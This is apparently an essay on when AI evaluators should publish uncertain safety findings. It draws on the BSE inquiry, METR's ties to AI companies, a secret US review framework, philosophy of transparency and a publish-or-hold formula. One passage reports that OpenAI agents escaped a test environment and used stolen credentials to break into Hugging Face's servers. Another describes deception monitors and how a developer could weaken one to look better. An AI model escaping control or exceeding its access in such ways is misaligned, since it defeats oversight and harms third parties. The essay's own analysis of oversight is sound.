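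The officials had some good reasons for caution. A panic in 1989 could have ruined many farmers over a danger that most advisers thought unlikely. Scientists also needed time to confirm that BSE was infecting people, and the inquiry concluded that they had linked the first human cases to BSE as early as they reasonably could. But even before that confirmation, officials could have told the public that the risk looked higher than it had in 1989. They could have said that beef was probably safe because of the ban, that some people might have eaten infected meat before it, and that scientists were still studying the danger. According to Brown and Jones, the officials' fear of panic also slowed measures that protected consumers. The alarm came anyway, and the European Union banned exports of British beef within a week of Dorrell's statement.

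Officials also heard too little disagreement. Times Higher Education quotes the inquiry's view that officials might usefully have tried to recruit "expertise from the wider scientific community". A speaker told the House of Commons that the official line had not recognised that any other view might be valid (Hansard, 2001). A specialist who disagreed might have kept reminding people of the working party's warning, although a larger panel would not have settled the science in 1989.

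### Can METR judge companies it depends on?

METR relies on AI companies for much of what it needs to review them. Its website says that it is funded by donations, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company that dislikes a review can refuse to take part in the next one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness across the industry. Companies usually grant access under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence what an assessment covers and whether the evaluators publish it.

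METR's people also have career ties to the companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano, had also worked at OpenAI. For part of 2023, while the team was still part of the center, Christiano was a trustee of the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

These ties give METR reasons to be lenient, but they don't show that it has been. The people best able to find a hidden weakness in a frontier company's monitoring have often worked at such a company, so excluding them all would leave reviewers who are easier to fool.

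Shared training can also lead experts to make the same honest mistake. Suppose each of five experts has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw. All five will miss it about 0.2% of the time if their errors are independent, but could miss it nearly 30% of the time if they all rely on the same wrong assumption. A panel of five people from the same few companies may therefore be little better than one person, even if none of them wants to please the developer.

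METR has published five reviews of risk ratings in Anthropic's reports, and each time it ended up agreeing that the risk was low or very low. But it also found the evidence inadequate in two of those reviews, and in another it thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. A captured reviewer would have had little reason to publish those criticisms. The agreement itself doesn't show whether METR is independent, because if the risk really was low, a deferential reviewer would have agreed with the ratings too. A case in which METR believed a company's rating was wrong would be a harder test.

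METR has taken several steps to limit the problem. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. When Anthropic revised a risk report in response to METR's criticism, METR published both versions of its own review, with an appendix explaining how they differed. Readers can therefore check whether the second version is more favorable, and why. METR also wrote that the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* had allowed it more editorial independence than it had in earlier projects.

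These safeguards depend largely on METR applying its own rules. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from a firm that did poor or biased work. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, including its president, Chris Painter, so some of the people this body would supervise helped write the proposal. This is also a conflict of interest, although the authors list their employers on the first page, and an organisation trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for a supervisor.

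### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even an independent reviewer needs a company's employees to be willing to talk to it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

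According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had shared.

The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. Korbak said the company told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material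 before sharing it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also reports that the researchers considered working with outside safety groups part of their roles.

By Korbak's account, communication with METR was the stated reason for one of the three dismissals, and it may have had nothing to do with the other two. Both sides could also be partly right, since someone can break a rule on sensitive information while trying to help an investigator, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The public can't tell which happened without seeing the rule and the messages.

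OpenAI needs some way to punish careless handling of secrets, because without one it would probably give evaluators less access to its staff and systems. But the researchers' letter warned that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals. An engineer at another company who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to METR, but not what he did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible. The evaluator will then hear less about weak signals, such as an odd transcript or a doubt about a test, because staff can easily keep those to themselves.

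A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing with the evaluator, before an investigation starts, on what staff may share. Someone outside the company could hear disputes about that agreement in confidence. The researchers asked for something broader when they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors work inside the company.

### A framework the public can't read

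Governments can also choose experts in secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release, and some "trusted partners" would also get early access. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August officials discussed the framework with a wider group, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that researchers, American allies and uninvited companies had to guess what it required.

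The executive order explicitly classifies the process for measuring models' hacking skills. A good reason for this, given in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that detailed tests could help attackers measure and improve their own systems. The secrecy around the rest of the framework is harder to explain. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the administration was protecting national security or just didn't want outside researchers' opinions.

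The government had to give legal reasons after Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the documents on 1 September. On 30 October officials withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they did so despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the grounds:

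| Withheld records | Length | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; protection of internal advice |
| Draft executive order, including discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | Protection of internal advice |
| Messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

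None of these reasons is that the public might misunderstand the documents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the reasons are valid.

The government says it drew its trusted partners from confidential lists of the AI companies' customers. A bank or a power company may have good reason to test a model early so it can repair its own systems. But outsiders can't check whether the government chose partners for their skill, their need for protection or their business with a particular developer. They also can't see whom it left out. Exclusion was also a problem when software companies fixed the Spectre flaws without telling many of the people who needed to know.

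Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is deciding which companies may release products and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Smaller AI companies complained on commercial grounds, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government was quietly giving some firms a head start. An official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. This answers the charge that only three firms were involved, but it doesn't explain how officials chose the others.

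More than two dozen organisations from the American left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted that officials should keep details useful to attackers secret, but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It argued that secrecy would make people suspect favouritism whether the government approved a model or blocked it. Its case is strong because the government could publish rules for choosing models and partners without publishing any test questions. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...*, adds that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, some of which run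 their own safety tests.

Some of the secret details became public immediately. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites several people briefed on the 4 August meetings, who said that the framework covered only closed models (ones that developers don't release for download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The public therefore got a second-hand summary of the least dangerous parts, with no official text to check it against.

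Leaks become more likely as the group of insiders grows. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten readers and 63% with a hundred. Outsiders can also steal the document. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Supervised reading on a company's premises would reduce the risk of theft, and a prepared public summary would limit the confusion if a leak occurred.

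Government testing bodies are an alternative to reviewers chosen by companies, but they can come under political pressure. The US Commerce Department has a centre for testing AI models called CAISSI, formerly CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its reports. His office also withheld the framework. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the department to justify blocking the reports and to explain why the White House had reportedly removed two of the centre's leaders. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the centre's independence because its staff were informally reporting to a White House office.

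Elected officials are entitled to direct much of the government's work, and the risk of helping attackers would justify removing dangerous details from individual reports by the centre. But a general ban on publication also hides reassuring results, errors in the tests and any disagreement between the testers and the officials above them.

### Which safeguards have been tried with AI?

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't solve the problem alone, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. They want auditors to see the confidential evidence and publish conclusions that other people can rely on, as financial auditors do. The company could not withhold these conclusions, while the full report would go to its board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator.

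AI companies have tried some of the possible safeguards, mostly voluntarily.

| Safeguard | Weakness it addresses | Use with AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers publish conclusions | Companies reassure the public about their own products | METR's reviews; Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Reviewers have financial or career ties to the company | METR's own policy |
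| Rotation | Reviewers grow close to one company | No known scheme |
| Published dissent | A small group hides its doubts | Partial: METR has reported divided opinion within its team |
| Selection by a third party | The company picks its own judge | Partial: government institutes choose their own testers, but companies usually control access |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff fear punishment for raising concerns | California law, in force since January 2026 |

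A published conclusion is only as reliable as the auditor's access allows. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how much the auditor had to take on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to run audits at the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues also want a conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. Under that rule, British officials could not have kept relying on the 1989 advice about beef after the science had changed.

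To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. A waiting period would give auditors less reason to be lenient with a company they hope to join. It would also shrink an already small pool of qualified people, so disclosure alone may be more practical at first.

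Rotation has a similar drawback. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's financial audit must hand over the role after five years. An AI company could change reviewers much sooner, but a new team would need weeks to learn how the company's systems work. METR found the miscount in Anthropic's staff survey only by studying the evidence closely. Rotating one or two members of a team each time would bring in fresh opinions without losing all of the team's knowledge. Rotation also does little good if the company picks each replacement.

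Third-party selection would address that problem directly. A regulator or accreditation body could assign reviewers from an approved list, and companies could pay into a common fund so that no reviewer depended on one client. Brundage and colleagues support accreditation, standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and new ways of paying for audits. The pressure on CAISSI is a reason to make the selecting body legally independent and require it to publish how it chooses reviewers.

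An easier safeguard is to let any panel member publish a short dissent, as judges do, with dangerous details removed. This would help most with uncertain findings. Readers learn much more from "four of five reviewers thought the flag was a false alarm" than from "reviewers found no cause for concern", and the fifth reviewer could explain what evidence would change her mind. A company might prefer panels that always agree, so the contract would need to guarantee the right to dissent.

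Whistleblower protection matters when all these arrangements fail. OpenAI once had agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped them in May 2024 after journalists reported on them. California's SB 53 now protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and pass reports to the company's directors.

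The law would protect someone in Korbak's position less, because it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the people staff may tell. An employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, so an uncertain finding, such as a monitor's alert with a 4% chance of revealing sabotage, might not qualify. A law could instead protect anyone who in good faith shows such an alert to an approved evaluator, who already has a duty to keep it confidential. The employee could then have the alert checked without first proving that the danger was real.

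## When is it better to show an uncertain finding only to experts?

Even a skilled and independent panel needs a good reason to keep a finding from everyone else. Philosophers have debated what counts as a good reason, mostly in cases involving doctors, climate scientists and public bodies.

### The right to know

Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* that institutions owe the public transparency whether or not it makes people compliant. The paper says it "gets the ethics backwards" to defend openness, as officials often do, on the grounds that it builds trust and that people who trust an institution follow its advice.

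The argument for a duty to disclose starts with the people a technology could harm. They may want to stop using it, press for regulation or carry on as before, and they need the evidence to choose. Anyone who withholds the evidence makes that choice for them, which is wrong even if they would have chosen badly and even if nobody ever finds out.

Withholding information from people for their own good is paternalism. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would not tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore thinks experts' frequent distrust of the public matters at least as much as the public's distrust of experts, which people often complain about.

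A developer that hides a 4% chance of deception because people might panic is being paternalistic, much as those doctors were with their patients. That criticism doesn't apply to hiding an attack method or a trade secret.

People can have a right to know about a risk without having a right to see every alert. Most of the flags from the engineer's monitor were false, and most people would learn very little from a full list. A developer could respect the right to know by publishing the number of flags, the number that turned out to be real, and any flags it could not explain after a first check.

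### O'Neill on openness that people can use

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that institutions should worry less about being trusted and more about being trustworthy. Trust benefits the people who give it only if it is well placed. To place it well, they need evidence of an institution's honesty, competence and reliability, in a form they can judge for themselves.

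Much of what institutions publish fails this test. Some of it is too complicated, such as the long consent forms that doctors give patients, and some is too simple. A league table that ranks schools by average exam passes is easy to read, but it assumes that a pass in one subject is worth the same as a pass in any other. O'Neill points out that public trust had fallen during two or three decades of stricter accountability. That is weak evidence that accountability reduced trust, since scandals could also explain the fall, and she accepts that some institutions deserved to lose trust.

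The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) sets four conditions for what it calls intelligent openness. People must be able to find the data, understand it, judge its reliability and use it. They might be able to find and understand a bare count of flagged transcripts, but not judge its reliability. An estimate of how many flags are real comes much closer to letting them do so, especially if the developer also publishes the record of earlier flags the estimate is based on.

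This is an argument for explaining a finding before publishing it, which might take days or weeks. It doesn't justify permanent secrecy, because people who see nothing have even less to judge by. O'Neill's chapter *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* accepts that transparency is "an effective antidote to secrecy" but says it "demands too little for effective communication". The Royal Society's summary lists commercial value, privacy, safety and security as legitimate limits on openness, but not the risk that readers will misunderstand.

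The Royal Society warns that making data usable for the public takes far more effort than sharing it with specialists. A small evaluation team can't write a careful public explanation of every odd result, so it has to choose the results that matter most to the public.

### John on trust that openness can damage

The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be open, transparent, sincere or honest. He bases his argument on how people accept scientific claims they can't check. They assume that scientific institutions are working well enough to endorse only claims that meet scientific standards, and that such claims deserve belief.

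Many people also have a mistaken picture of how good science works, and may think, for instance, that a good scientist never clings to a theory. When they see ordinary scientific work close up, they may conclude that the institution is broken and reject true claims. In 2009, for example, someone made public climate scientists' private emails, one of which mentioned using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The emails caused a scandal, but according to Moore, closer inspection later showed nothing like corruption or fraud.

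AI evaluators' private messages could look bad to outsiders. "The grader is garbage, rerun it" might be a sensible response to a faulty marking program, but it could sound like cheating.

John goes further and argues that experts may sometimes hide uncertainty to lead people to true beliefs. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent opposite of misleading. In his example, a shepherd shouts that a pack of wolves is attacking when there is only one, because the villagers would ignore a single wolf. Figdor (2023) explains in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* that John accepts honesty as the default but thinks effectiveness can matter more. Many experts already do this. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues argue about the effects of trade agreements in seminars but leave the caveats out of public debate, for fear of giving "ammunition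 to the barbarians".

Moore points out that well-leading works only on people who already trust the speaker and don't know what the speaker is doing. An AI company describing the dangers of its own product can't count on that trust. Figdor objects that the shepherd treats the villagers' beliefs as tools. John himself condemns "wishful speaking", or asserting poorly established claims to serve a practical goal, because it manipulates people's beliefs. Figdor sees the same disrespect in a well-meant exaggeration. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position and counts him among the "epistemic paternalists".

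Van der Bles and colleagues found in experiments that giving a range barely changed people's trust in the source, which also weakens the case for hiding uncertainty. They did not test what happens when people read experts' private messages, so John's worry about showing how experts work is still plausible.

John's rule against wishful speaking would forbid some official reassurance. After the evidence had changed, British officials who called beef safe to prevent a panic were asserting a doubtful claim for a practical purpose. It is less clear how the rule applies to an institution that says nothing. John's *Scientific deceit* (2018) treats the ethics of silence as a complication that arises when drug companies manage research from behind the scenes.

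Moore's most useful reply is that people seldom judge experts without help. They rely on others who have studied the matter, such as members of parliament, journalists or campaign groups. During the AIDS crisis, the activist group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many people affected by the disease relied on its judgement. Byrne's committee could have examined METR's unredacted evidence about Anthropic on the public's behalf. If the danger is that people will misread raw material, the developer can show it to groups the public trusts, and John's argument gives no reason to refuse them.

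Developers also have a reason to publish selectively. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust, while openness about bad news lowers it. The paper proposes teaching people that science is fallible, and doesn't recommend lying. But a company that wanted to be trusted could publish its tentative good news and share its tentative bad news only with experts. To prevent this, it should commit in advance to publishing good and bad findings once they reach the same level of confidence.

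### Nguyen on experts who must explain themselves

O'Neill worried that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks the damage can go deeper. Experts often act on reasons that outsiders can't follow, including judgements they have learned from long experience and can't fully put into words. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they may respond in three ways:

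- *Deception.* They act as before but invent a simpler reason for the public.
- *Limitation.* They do only what they can defend in public.
- *Guidance.* They start to choose what to do by the reasons the public would accept.

Publishing simple results can encourage people to improve their scores in harmful ways. Charity Navigator long rated American charities mainly on how little they spent on overhead, and charities competed for better ratings by cutting staff they needed. If people ranked AI developers by how many deception flags they reported, a developer could improve its position by making its monitor less sensitive. An evaluator might also choose a multiple-choice test because it produces a simple score, even if spending a week reading transcripts would reveal more.

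Nguyen calls transparency "rough medicine" but thinks it is worth its drawbacks when the stakes are high and the experts may be corrupt or biased. It is also easier to justify when the experts lack some of the knowledge the task requires. His example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. Its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, but people who build such programs are not experts on fairness. AI evaluators are in a similar position when they decide how much risk is acceptable.

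Being open with fellow experts does less harm than being open with the public, because experts are more likely to understand. But the closer reviewers are to the people they review, the less reason the public has to trust them. METR's ties to AI companies raise the same problem. Nguyen recommends occasionally opening experts' records for inspection instead of watching experts all the time.

A company could also publish its results and keep most of its internal discussions private. Moore describes the economist Andrea Prat's argument that investors do better by checking a fund manager's returns than by demanding explanations of the manager's strategy. That works because the returns arrive every year. Nobody can judge a warning about an AI catastrophe by waiting to see whether one happens, so outsiders also need some of the reasoning behind the warning.

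### Weighing publication against secrecy

A simple comparison can show which facts matter most when an evaluator decides whether to publish a finding now or show it only to experts. The numbers are invented for illustration, and all gains and losses use the same made-up unit.

- $p$ is the chance that the finding is true.
- $B$ is the benefit of a full response if it is true.
- $k$ is the share of $B$ that experts can secure alone.
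- $q$ is the chance that someone exposes the secrecy.
- $T$ is the trust then lost.
- $C$ is the cost of the public's reaction to a false finding.
- $h$ is the harm from publishing dangerous details.

If the finding is true, publishing brings the full benefit, while telling only experts brings $kB$. Secrecy also risks a loss of trust. Publishing is therefore better when

$$p(1-k)B + qT > (1-p)C + h.$$

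Suppose that $p=0.1$, $B=100$, $k=0.8$, $q=0.3$, $T=10$, $C=5$ and $h=0$. The left side is $2+3=5$ and the right side is 4.5, so the evaluator should publish. If experts can secure 95% of the benefit instead of 80%, the left side falls to 3.5 and the evaluator should hold the finding back. The answer changes at $k=0.85$, and nobody could estimate $k$ that precisely. Other small changes also reverse it:

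| Assumptions | For publishing | For holding | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5.0 | 4.5 | Publish |
| Chance of being true is 4% | 3.8 | 4.8 | Hold |
| Nobody would ever expose the secrecy | 2.0 | 4.5 | Hold |
| Experts can secure 95% | 3.5 | 4.5 | Hold |
| Experts can secure 95%; clearer wording cuts $C$ to 3 | 3.5 | 2.7 | Publish |
| Experts can secure 95%, but miss a fifth of true findings | 5.4 | 4.5 | Publish |
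| Experts can secure 95%; hiding a true finding costs 50 in trust, not 10 | 4.7 | 4.5 | Publish |

The formula can also be rearranged to give the lowest probability at which publishing is worthwhile:

$$p^{*} = \frac{C+h-qT}{(1-k)B+C}.$$

The cut-off is 8% with the starting values and 20% if experts can secure 95% of the benefit. So there can be a case for holding back a finding because it is probably false, but the cut-off depends on the other values in the formula.

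A clear explanation can reduce the harm from misreading, which is mostly in $C$, but not the danger posed by the details, which is in $h$.

The formula leaves out expert error. If experts can secure 95% of the benefit whenever they recognise a true finding, publishing becomes the better choice once they miss more than about one true finding in ten. The formula also assumes that the choice is final. If another week of testing would probably settle the question, waiting a week does little harm and avoids most of the false alarms. But if no test could settle it, waiting only prolongs the secrecy.

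The calculation also has no term for people's right to know. In the starting example, fear of exposure provides 3 of the 5 points in favour of publishing, so a company that kept secrets better would have less reason to be open. Williams-Jones objects to this kind of reasoning. Anyone who values respect for people's right to know at more than 1 point on this scale would publish even when experts can secure 95% of the benefit.

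Finally, if the developer chooses the numbers itself, it can always justify keeping quiet by assuming that its experts will handle the problem. An outside reviewer could agree on rough numbers with the developer before any finding comes up, when neither knows which answer the developer will want.

### Four policies

An evaluator has more options than publishing everything or nothing.

| Policy | What the public learns | Main advantage | Main weakness |
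|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication with clear formats | The result, its uncertainty, the methods and how often similar findings were right | Outsiders can check the finding and help | Dangerous details become public |
| Existence and confidence only | What kind of finding it is, how serious it would be and how likely it is to be true | The public knows of the risk, but attackers get no method | Readers can't check the estimate |
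| Expert review with a deadline | The outcome, by a fixed date | Experts have time to test the finding | The deadline may come too late |
| Open-ended restriction | Nothing, unless the gatekeeper decides otherwise | Details that remain dangerous stay private | Nobody has to correct a mistake or revisit the decision |

Project Zero's early notices are a version of the second policy, but they don't include a level of confidence. Existing disclosure schemes for AI evaluations mostly restrict information without a deadline. Evaluators can also combine the policies, for example by announcing that a finding exists and setting a date for the full account.

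### A weak sign of deception in an internal model

Suppose the engineer's monitor flags a transcript from an unreleased model, with a 4% chance that the deception is real. The reason to wait before publishing is that only the developer uses the model and can restrict it the same day, while the public can do almost nothing about it yet. The danger of the details isn't a reason for secrecy here, because the transcript would help attackers very little. If experts can secure 95% of the benefit and the other starting values stay the same, the comparison is 3.2 for publishing and 4.8 for holding.

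The best policy is expert review with a deadline. The engineer should read the transcript before anyone announces anything, and most flags will need no further review. The developer can publish the totals every few months. If staff can't explain the transcript, they should give it to an outside reviewer, because the developer gains from an innocent explanation. The developer should then publish the case within, say, 30 days, even if it is still unresolved, and state how many similar flags out of the total have been real.

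An immediate public notice without that record would worry people and give them little information to judge the case by. Limiting access to experts with no end date would be worse, because a promise to publish "once confirmed" could keep the case secret forever.

The developer should move faster if the model's work already reaches people outside the developer, for instance as code in a product. Customers may need to check that code, so telling only the developer's experts would no longer be enough to get nearly all of the benefit. The developer should tell any customer directly affected by the suspected deception without waiting for the public report.

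### Possible biological misuse of a released model

Suppose testers find signs that a public model helps novices plan part of a dangerous biological procedure, but the margin of error runs from no effect to a large one. Publishing the prompts that produced the help could still be dangerous, because an attacker could try them and see whether they work.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the finding is true, a full response would be worth 500 units, and experts alone could achieve 90% of that. The values for trust and false alarms stay as before. If publishing the prompts would do an expected 30 units of harm, full publication would have a total expected benefit of 13 and a total expected harm of 34. A notice without the prompts might do only 1 unit of harm. Even if the notice improved the response only half as much as full publication would, its total expected benefit would be 8 and its total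 expected harm 5.

The public should learn that the finding exists and how confident the testers are, but only the developer, a government agency and a few specialists should see the prompts. The notice could state the range and explain that the test used a safer stand-in for the real procedure. It shouldn't call the risk "low" just because the testers are unsure.

The timing of a public notice matters because even a vague one could attract people who want to misuse the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can add safeguards within days, and the testers should give it a short deadline to do so before they name the model. Those safeguards won't be enough if people have already downloaded the model, but experts may still protect the public in other ways, such as warning companies that make DNA to order. The notice would then let the public and legislators decide whether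 similar models should be available for download.

Open-ended restriction is justified here only for the dangerous prompts, since they might still work on any publication date set in advance. An independent reviewer could check them every six months and release any that are no longer dangerous. If later tests show that the model doesn't help novices after all, the evaluators should publish that too, and they could probably release much more of the evidence.

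### A doubtful deepfake score on an election video

Three days before an election, a video appears to show a candidate taking a bribe. A detector gives it a 60% chance of being AI-generated. Telling only experts would do little good, because voters must decide whether to believe the video. Exposing a fake would also do little good after election day, so a 90-day deadline would be useless.

If the video is real, calling it a probable fake would also do serious harm, because it would lead voters to dismiss true evidence and could ruin the reputation of the person who recorded it. Suppose this harm is 100 units, exposing a fake is worth 100, and experts can secure 10% of that benefit alone. If the chance of a fake really is 60%, publishing the score adds an expected benefit of 54 (60% of the remaining 90) and an expected harm of 40 (40% of 100).

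But if only one in ten disputed election videos is fake, the true chance that a video with this score is fake could be about 14%, as with the student essays. The comparison is then 15.6 for publishing and 86 against, so the same score can support opposite decisions.

A newsroom should send the video to forensic specialists and ask for their conclusions within hours. Until then, it shouldn't publish the score alone. It should show the score to the candidate and the person who supplied the video, since either may have the original file or know something else that explains the score. By a set time, such as noon on the day before the vote, the newsroom should publish the specialists' conclusions and reasoning, along with what reporters have learned about where the video came from.

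The analysis may well be inconclusive, since even the best tools fail on many difficult files. The newsroom should still report that result, because the video is already public and voters will judge it either way. It should also explain that an inconclusive result is not evidence of a fake, or the candidate could use the result to dismiss a genuine recording.
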